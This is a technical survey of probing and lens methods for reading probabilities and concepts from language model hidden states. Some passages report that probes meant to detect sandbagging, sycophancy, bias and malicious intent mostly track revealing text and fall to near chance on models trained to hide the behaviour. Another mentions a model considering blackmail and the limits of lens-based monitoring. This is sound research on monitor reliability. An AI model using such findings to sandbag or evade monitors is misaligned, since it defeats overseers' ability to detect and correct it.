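Even after recalibration, a probe gives only one number, and it can arrive at 50% in two different ways. It may have seen many similar cases with evenly mixed labels, or no similar cases. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, give the example of an olive. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more examples wouldn't settle the question, because the category is fuzzy. But if someone sees an olive in a martini glass, learns that it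 is a "blicket", and must judge whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket, they might put the probability at 60% because they have seen only one example.

A Gaussian process probe keeps these apart by not committing to one set of weights. It starts with a broad distribution over possible classifiers, and each labelled example shifts that distribution, mostly for hidden states that point in a similar direction. For a new hidden state $h$, each classifier proposes a probability $g(h)$, and the method summarises the proposals in three numbers:

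- The judged probability is their average, $E[g(h)]$.
- Episteme is $-H[g(h)]$, the negative entropy of the proposals, which is higher when they agree more closely.
- Alea is $E[-g\ln g-(1-g)\ln(1-g)]$, the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if one knew which classifier was right. Its maximum is 0.69, for a fair coin.

A simplified calculation shows how two examples can change the distribution for $g$ without changing its average. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues start from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which has an average of 50% but lies mostly near 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 46 points. Each positive example adds 5 to the first parameter, and each negative example adds 5 to the second. After one of each at the same hidden state, the distribution is Beta(5.1, 5.1). The average is still 50%, but the standard deviation has fallen to 15 points and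 alea has risen from 0.13 to 0.65. The average is now based on some evidence that the label is a toss-up, whereas before it was based on no examples.

On real pictures, the method gave the olive a 57% probability of being a fruit, with an episteme of 2.3. It gave the olive on the tree a 91% probability of being a blicket, with an episteme of 0.49. An ordinary probe would have reported about 91% for the second case, without the low episteme as a warning.

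Ordinary probes did badly in a test with deliberately mixed labels. Wang and colleagues trained 100 logistic probes on resampled versions of the same examples and averaged them. With eight or more examples, this ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the true chance of a positive label was 50%. That would be expected if each probe could separate its few examples perfectly. The Gaussian process probe settled around 50%, with high episteme.

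High alea means that similar activations came with mixed labels. Wang and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as how fuzzy a concept is to the model, but their test supports only the narrower interpretation, because they created the fuzziness by randomly flipping labels they gave the probe and left the image network unchanged. The network may be failing to distinguish the cases, or the labels may be inconsistent, and alea doesn't distinguish these causes. The method has the advantage of measuring the probe's own epistemic uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues have tested it only on images so far. Neither episteme nor alea measures the model's confidence in its answer.

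### Why a good probe should beat the output

Suppose that a researcher has enough data and a well-calibrated probe, and that the probe predicts the truth better than the model's own "yes" and "no". This may look like a sign that the model is holding something back, but basic information theory predicts it. Mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on $X$ can increase it. If an output $O$ is computed from a hidden state $H$, then for any label $Y$,

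$$I(Y;O)\le I(Y;H)$$

In a simplified example, a hidden state has just two numbers, one representing what people usually write about Australia's capital and the other representing what an atlas shows. If the unembedding uses only the first number, the output carries information about the atlas only to the extent that what people write matches the atlas, but a probe can use both numbers.

For the last layer, the probe's advantage follows from the formulas. The model's margin between "yes" and "no" is $(W_{\text{yes}}-W_{\text{no}})\cdot \text{LN}(h_L)$, where $W_{\text{yes}}$ and $W_{\text{no}}$ are two rows of the unembedding. Applying $\sigma$ to this margin gives the probability of "yes" after rescaling the two answers to sum to one. This is a logistic probe on the rescaled hidden state, with $w=W_{\text{yes}}-W_{\text{no}}$ and $b=0$, so the model's own yes/no probability is one of the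 candidates that probe training chooses from. With unlimited data and no penalty, training on truth labels can't give a higher loss than this candidate, and it will give a lower one unless the model's own weights are already the best for predicting truth. A fairer comparison would at least apply Platt scaling to the model's margin, using the same labels, before crediting the probe with any further advantage.

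In a middle layer, the inequality applies only to the hidden states at all positions together, because later attention steps can bring in information from other positions, so the output is not a function of a single hidden state. The inequality also concerns the information that is present, which may be more than a particular probe extracts. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that a probe's average loss on new data gives only a lower bound on the information. This bound is too low by the average KL divergence between the true label frequencies and the probe's probabilities.

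That shortfall can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT, an earlier language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information, since they also identify the word. But in six of the languages, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT than for fastText.

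The same inequality also applies one step earlier, because a model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about any label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the hidden states contain just as much, since different sentences almost certainly get different vectors. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model's representations. This is even clearer for truth labels, since the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" fully determines its own label for a reader who knows the geography.

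Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this by counting only the information that a limited observer can use. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction functions available to the observer, such as all logistic probes. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any function in $\mathcal V$ can achieve when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without seeing $X$. For balanced labels, the loss without $X$ is 1 bit. If the best probe always answers 80% or 20% and is calibrated, its loss is 0.72 bits, so the usable information is 0.28 bits. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information.

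Their main example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes it usable, so computation can increase usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. The layers of a language model can likewise make information easier for a probe to use.

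The output can therefore also be more accurate than the probe. Suppose a statement is true when exactly one of two numbers in a middle layer is positive. No flat boundary separates the true cases from the false ones, so a logistic probe may do no better than 50%. If later layers combine the two numbers, the output can still be right every time. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states might give 99%, so the probability for a given hidden state depends on which functions the researcher allowed the probe to use.

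Researchers disagree about which functions to allow in $\mathcal V$. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the total information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that the aim is to estimate usable information, not total information, and that choosing $\mathcal V$ means stating a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. This seems to describe probing experiments better. It also means that a probe probability is always relative to a class of probes, which is odd for a model's credence.

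### Memorised labels and telltale text

A flexible probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb, and retrained the probe on these tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

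A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's selectivity is only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely changed accuracy on the real tags, at 97.2%, but lowered it to 80.6% on the random ones.

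Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks by asking why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is partly memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, which truth probes work on. But Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026, and low selectivity remains a useful warning.

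Belinkov's survey also describes a control in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states, which shows that a model can retain information merely because it was in the input.

For that reason, it helps to measure what a hidden state adds to a simpler source of information. Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing, which trains one probe on the simpler source alone and another on that source together with the hidden state, then takes the difference in performance. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of the fading disappeared once they conditioned on the identity of the word, because the later layers had largely lost information that the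 word alone already provides.

A probe that monitors a model for bad behaviour may simply be picking up on what the transcript says. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text often revealed the behaviour, for instance in a system prompt or in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out the revealing text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and the AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

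Some other probes depend on similar cues. In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), the AUC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Random guessing gives 0.5, so without those words the probes ranked the malicious prompt below the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail to generalise to free-form prompts.

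The hidden states may still contain information beyond the wording. If a telltale phrase predicts nearly every training label, using a subtler feature would barely lower the loss, even when one is present, and a probe trained on filtered text might find it. But if most of the sandbagging examples in training had a system prompt with instructions to sandbag, a probe's 95% may be little more than the frequency of sandbagging among transcripts with such a prompt, in which case anyone who read the prompt could have made the same estimate without looking inside the model.

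## Reading word predictions from intermediate layers

Much of the trouble with the probes for sandbagging and malicious intent came from their labelled training examples. A lens needs no such labels. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and uses the model's own unembedding to score every item in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities cover the same outcomes as the output distribution, so a researcher can compare the two with KL divergence or track one word's probability from layer to layer. The three best-known lenses often give different probabilities for the same hidden state, because each relies on a different assumption about the remaining layers, so these layer-by-layer probabilities may not show how the model arrives at its prediction.

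The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The last hidden state is the one at layer $\ell$ plus the updates $u_k$ that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L$$

The logit lens treats the later updates as zero and applies the final rescaling and the unembedding straight away:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

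Suppose that at layer 20 the Sydney question has a margin of −0.4 between "yes" and "no", and that the later layers add 2.6 (ignoring the rescaling, which complicates the sum). The logit lens then gives "yes" 40% at layer 20, while the model's output gives it 90%. The later layers may add about 2 to this margin for any question, in which case the 40% comes from an incomplete sum and need not mean that the model was uncertain at layer 20.

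### Bias and predictable updates

In GPT-2, the lens's distributions approach the model's output distribution fairly steadily from layer to layer. The method works less well on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next one.

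They also measured the lens's bias, meaning its tendency to give some words too much probability across the board. To do this, they averaged the lens's distribution over many positions in many texts, averaged the model's output distribution over the same positions, and took the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

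Belrose and colleagues argue that a series this biased can't be a rational agent's belief changing in response to evidence. If an agent expects to raise its probability for something later, it already has reason to raise it now. Its current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later:

$$p_{\text{now}} = E[\,p_{\text{later}} \mid \text{what the agent knows now}\,]$$

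An agent that breaks this rule will accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the output gives it 5% and "the" does come next 5% of the time. Suppose the agent also sells tickets that pay $1 if the next word is "the", priced at the lens's probabilities. A buyer would pay an average of 1 cent per ticket and get back an average of 5 cents, so the agent would lose an average of 4 cents on each ticket.

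The argument shows that the logit lens's numbers are not a rational agent's successive credences, but it doesn't show that the model is irrational, because the decoding may be at fault. Belrose and colleagues give evidence that the decoding is at least partly at fault. The covariance of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one, so the unembedding may misread earlier states. The comparison with a rational agent is also imperfect because later layers mostly process the same text further, and an ideal agent would already have drawn every conclusion the text supports.

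### Fitting a lens to the output

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the hidden state before decoding it. Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$, which changes the coordinates, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which stands in for the average of the missing updates:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

If the later layers add 2 to the Sydney margin on average, the constant alone raises it from −0.4 to 1.6, and "yes" from 40% to 83%. Belrose and colleagues start with a matrix that changes nothing and adjust it over 250 training steps to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's output distribution to the lens's, keeping the model's weights fixed. This assumes that one affine map per layer (a matrix and a constant) can approximate everything the remaining layers do. Their lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next word better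 in every model they tried.

Low bias is a weak achievement by itself, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose the output distribution over two words is (0.9, 0.1) for one text and (0.1, 0.9) for another, and the lens gives (0.5, 0.5) both times. The two averages are identical, so the bias is zero. But for each text the KL divergence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

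The tuned lens's training loss does penalise this lens, because it compares the distributions text by text. But if the hidden states at that layer don't distinguish the two texts, (0.5, 0.5) is the best any lens can do. In general, if training could choose any function of the hidden state, the loss would be lowest when the lens gave the average of all the output distributions that follow that state. Such a lens could never drift in a predictable direction. So a tuned lens passing the test that the logit lens failed mainly shows that the fitting worked, and doesn't show that the model has rational beliefs at each layer.

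Something like the (0.5, 0.5) case occurs in practice. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) fitted a tuned lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every text.

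### Does the lens use what the model uses?

Belrose and colleagues also ran two tests to check whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. The first uses a method they call causal basis extraction. They find the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changes the lens's distribution most, as measured by KL divergence. To erase a direction, they set the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erase each direction in the model itself, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's output distribution changes.

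At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that influenced the lens more also tended to influence the model more (Spearman's rank correlation of 0.89). None of the directions tested strongly influenced the lens but barely influenced the model. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined in Gemma did worse on a similar test, since it gave weight to many features with almost no effect on the answer.

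The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether changing the hidden state also shifts the lens's and the model's predictions in the same direction. If a change doubles the lens's probability for "dog", it should raise the model's probability for "dog" too. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most important directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen text. They compared the change in the lens's log probabilities (the stimulus) with the change in the model's (the response), using a cosine similarity that gives rare words less weight. In Pythia 160M, the alignment rose towards the later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

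These results are good evidence that the tuned lens isn't exploiting features the model doesn't use, but they can't show that the model has already computed the lens's prediction by that layer. A "lens" that ran all the remaining layers would pass both tests perfectly, yet it would give the model's final output at every layer.

### What should a lens predict?

Belrose and colleagues present fitting the lens to the model's own output as a safeguard. A probe fitted to correct answers can pick up facts that the model has not learned, but picking up such facts does not help a lens match the model's output. Fitting to the output can be a drawback when the model works something out on the way to its answer but never writes it.

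Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Do Llamas Work in English?* with Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. Their prompts gave four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word 花 nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

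They avoided the tuned lens because they expected its training to "optimize away" the English signal. Suppose the hidden state at layer 60 always points to "flower" when the final output is 花. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, it would learn to map that state to 花. It would predict the output correctly but no longer show that the hidden state pointed to "flower".

A tuned lens's prediction at an intermediate layer doesn't always match the model's final output, though. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens was more accurate at some intermediate layer than the model was at its last. In three of the models, the lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and was no better than guessing by the final layer. The lens was fitted to ordinary text, so it probably predicts the output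 that such a hidden state would usually lead to, while the false examples make the later layers behave unusually.

Even when a tuned lens is fitted to the model's output, its scores can contain information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept images questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" and recorded the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. Another probe, using only these scores, could recover much that the question had not asked about, such as the sphere's size and material.

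### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published a third lens in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on how the output would respond to a small change in the hidden state. If one number in the hidden state rises by 0.01 and a number in the final hidden state rises by 0.02 as a result, the slope is 2. The Jacobian is the matrix of all such slopes. It varies with the text and the position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

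$$J_\ell = E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the hidden state and $t'$ is any position from $t$ onwards, so the average includes effects on later words as well as the next one. The lens then replaces the remaining layers with this single matrix:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

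The J-lens relies on the assumption that average linear effects across many texts also describe what a hidden state does in the text at hand. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which the J-lens matrix, $J_\ell$, leaves the hidden state unchanged. Like the tuned lens, the J-lens needs text for fitting, but its matrix is computed from the model's own derivatives rather than trained to match an output.

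The lens's scores look like next-word probabilities because of the softmax. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model counted to five, the lens's top words included "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the task, and "thoughts" and "consciousness", which relate to the instruction to introspect. The lens switched to the next word the model would write only in the last few layers.

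Suppose the lens gives "halfway" 40% just before the model writes "four" with a probability of 99%, and "halfway" never appears in the reply. The formula estimates what a hidden state like this one tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many other texts. The 40% is therefore not the probability that "halfway" comes next or appears later in this reply. The softmax then makes the words' percentages add up to 100%, even when the words don't exclude each other. If "halfway" and "thoughts" have equal scores well above all others, each gets about 50%, however strongly the hidden state promotes both. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a hidden state influences what the model says.

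Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matched Sonnet 4.5's next-word distribution. The tuned lens was closest at every depth. The J-lens was furthest through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not design the J-lens to predict the output. That is reasonable, but it also means that a J-lens probability can't be treated as the model's probability for a word.

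### Average slopes and best-fitting lines

The tuned lens and the J-lens differ partly because the tuned lens captures a correlation, while the J-lens measures an effect. An outside review of the work, invited by Anthropic, explains that the tuned lens is fitted to predict the final output from the hidden state, so its predictions include what later layers usually compute from that state. The J-lens instead uses a slope, which measures how the output would change if the hidden state contained slightly more of something. Such a small change is unlikely to trigger new inferences in the later layers.

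In one idealised case, though, the two approaches agree. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result known as Stein's lemma to show that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average slope equals the slope of the best-fitting line:

$$E[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ stands for the remaining layers, and it outputs the average of the final hidden states from the current position onwards. On this view, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of that average.

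Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$ and the later layers cube it. If $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope of the best-fitting line and the average slope of the curve are both 3. But if $h$ is always either 1 or −1, its cube equals $h$, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1, while the curve's slope at both points is still 3. Real hidden states are not exactly normal, so the two methods can give different results. The proof also treats the output as a function of one hidden state, but the later layers of a transformer also use hidden states at other positions. Correlations with those other states affect the slope of a fitted line but are excluded when the slope is computed with those states held fixed.

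Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-normal hidden states were larger in layers further from the output. They suggest this explains the J-lens's poor results in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total slope size. Many of these pairs link a position to the output at the same position or just after it, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, much of the text. "Later words" in the lens's definition therefore mostly means words that come soon after, plus a few at key positions. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest slopes made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

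### Finding the steps before an answer

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled prompts in which the model has to work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, the answer was the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" lower down in some of its rankings.

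Across six types of prompt, the J-lens was the best at ranking the known intermediate word near the top, and the tuned lens was the worst. On two of the types, the tuned lens found almost none of the intermediate words. Gurnee and colleagues note that in those cases the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token had little chance of finding them. The comparison is fair for its purpose of finding hidden steps, but it excludes the final answer by design, so it doesn't show that the J-lens is better at measuring what the model is about to output. The outside review attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later words.

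A word near the top of a list could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the word's representation would change the model's answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the hidden states' components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

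Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Even so, the model may use a word in the lens for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and had it name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or check whether the language changed partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. When they exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the model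 uses the word in the lens to name the language and the author, but the word has almost no bearing on how it continues the text or checks for a change of language.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. This is a more careful conclusion than "Llama thinks in English". They measured how closely the hidden states align with the directions that the unembedding uses for words, compared with how closely those directions align with one another. In the 80-layer version of the model, this figure stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the logit lens's top word changed from English to Chinese. So while the top word was English, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that the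 lens can't detect.

The softmax can exaggerate such a lean. If a hidden state for the concept of a flower gives "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 10, and all other words score far lower, the lens gives the English word 88%. The model may still have no tendency to write "flower" in reply to this prompt, because later layers reliably add the information that the answer should be in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues describe the logit lens as giving approximate access to the model's "internal beliefs about what should be the output". But by their own account of the middle layers, the 88% would reflect which words lie near a concept more than what the model believes the output should be.

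Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, as well as the Chinese answer, 大. When they exchanged the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长, "long" in Chinese, so the English-labelled directions affect the Chinese answer. This doesn't show that the directions are exclusively English, because, as the outside review notes, those for "big" and 大 may overlap a good deal, in which case exchanging one also moves the other. The review adds that English words may rank highest partly because their unembedding vectors are longer, which spreads their scores more widely.

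A lens's readout also depends on the language of the text used to fit it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one J-lens to English text and another to Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the top word was "London" with the English-fitted lens and 伦敦 with the Chinese-fitted one. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top words on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with only 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language. In Qwen3.5-9B, 39 of 80 prompts appeared to go through English when read with one lens and through Chinese when read with the other.

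The lenses agreed more on content than on language. He et al. broke the unembedding into features that related words share, and found that the same main feature gave "London" and 伦敦 their high scores. At the layer this example came from, the lenses had the same main feature on 75% of prompts, although their top words differed on 51%. Claims about which concept a hidden state contains may therefore be reliable even when claims about its language aren't.

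*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared lenses with a probe that groups a model's hidden states into one cluster per language. The probe gives the probability that a new hidden state belongs to each cluster, without decoding any words. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the cluster probe gave more to the languages in the task. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, and the results were closer in models trained to handle many languages.

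The lenses' probabilities of "English" depend on which words the unembedding can extract from a hidden state, while the cluster probe's probability depends on which other hidden states that state resembles. A state can be close to the French cluster and still decode as an English word. Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement between the methods as information about how models process several languages, and conclude that no single probe reveals an internal common language.

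The lean towards English in the middle layers of some models is probably more than an artefact of the logit lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the lens with patching, in which researchers copy hidden states from one run into another to find where they change the result. For prompts going from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens's total probability for common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text stayed at 5% to 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. Patching showed mostly the same sequence, with an early default to English and the Latin alphabet and a later switch to the target language. But the 47% doesn't measure how strongly the model favours English, because another lens would give a different number.

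### Limits of the Jacobian lens and a later variant

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their J-lens. It has one direction per vocabulary item, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. When a model was considering blackmail, for example, the lens showed only the fragment "black". Its output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without any sign of how they are related. Some of the top words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They do not claim that monitoring the lens's words would be enough to catch a model's harmful plans, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass those words.

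The lens also leaves most of the hidden state undescribed. Gurnee and colleagues took the hidden-state vectors for a range of concepts and split each into a part that a combination of 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they told the model to think of something in a category and then replaced that part with another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The J-lens therefore seems to find a small part of the hidden state that matters a great deal for what a model can report, while other computations may use the rest.

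In early layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise. Barez and colleagues give its useful range in Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, after which it converges on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. Results from a later variant, the R-lens, at least partly support the second explanation. The R-lens treats some factors in the network as constants when computing the slopes. *U-Space* (2026) explains that this limits the build-up of errors as the calculation works backwards through the layers, and gives cleaner results in earlier ones.

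In its developers' tests, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5 when the model read the word "Verona", while the J-lens ranked it below a thousand other words. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. Erasing its directions for intermediate concepts also generally lowered the models' accuracy more than erasing the J-lens's directions did, so the R-lens's directions had more effect on the models' answers. A lens may fail to detect a concept that is already present in a layer, so someone using it to find where a model reaches an answer may pick too late a layer.

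## Information the next-word distribution does not contain

Like a lens, the output distribution can describe a hidden state only in words from the vocabulary. But to predict text well, a model may need to track something that no single next word expresses, such as how far a repeating pattern has progressed or whether the writer tends to make mistakes. Researchers can fit a probe to predict such things, and the probe's probability may differ greatly from the output probabilities without either being wrong.

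### Beliefs about a hidden source

A hidden Markov model generates text one symbol at a time. At each moment it is in one of several states that a reader can't see, and that state determines how likely each symbol is. These states belong to the process that generates the text, not to the network, so "source states" is a safer name for them.

An ideal predictor knows how the process works but not which source state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each one, given the text so far. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is its belief state. The probability of the next symbol $x$ is then a weighted average over the source states:

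$$P(x \mid \text{text}) = \sum_i \eta_i \, P(x \mid i)$$

Different belief states can give the same average. Suppose there are three sources, which emit "0" with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and otherwise emit "1". One source writes the whole text. A predictor that is torn between the two extreme sources and a predictor that is certain of the middle one both give "0" a probability of 0.5, but they react differently when a "0" arrives:

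| Belief in the three sources | Probability of "0" | Belief after seeing "0" | Probability of another "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.68 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |

In the first row, Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the chance that its source would have produced the "0", which gives 0.1 and 0.4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the new prediction is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. A probe for the middle source should give 0% in the first row and 100% in the second, while the output is 50% in both.

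Ordinary sequences produce the same ambiguity. If all three sources are equally likely at the start, the first prediction is 50%. After ten 0s and ten 1s in any order, the prediction is 50% again, but the middle source has a probability of 98%. A 0 at the start of the text would raise the prediction to 62%, but a 0 after those twenty symbols would raise it only to 50.4%.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a predictor that remembered only its current next-symbol probabilities would therefore make worse predictions later. They group two texts together only if both imply the same probabilities for every possible continuation, however long. In the table, the probability of "00" is 0.34 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. This information is missing from the next-symbol distribution, but someone could recover a belief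 state of this kind without a probe by asking the model for the probabilities of longer continuations.

Riechers and colleagues also tested the theory against behaviour by training transformers on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. If the bag holds coins with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads and the coin drawn is fair, an ideal predictor's average loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.02 after the first toss, because any single result makes the coin biased toward that result look more likely. The loss falls again as the tosses even out. The trained networks' losses followed the predicted curves.

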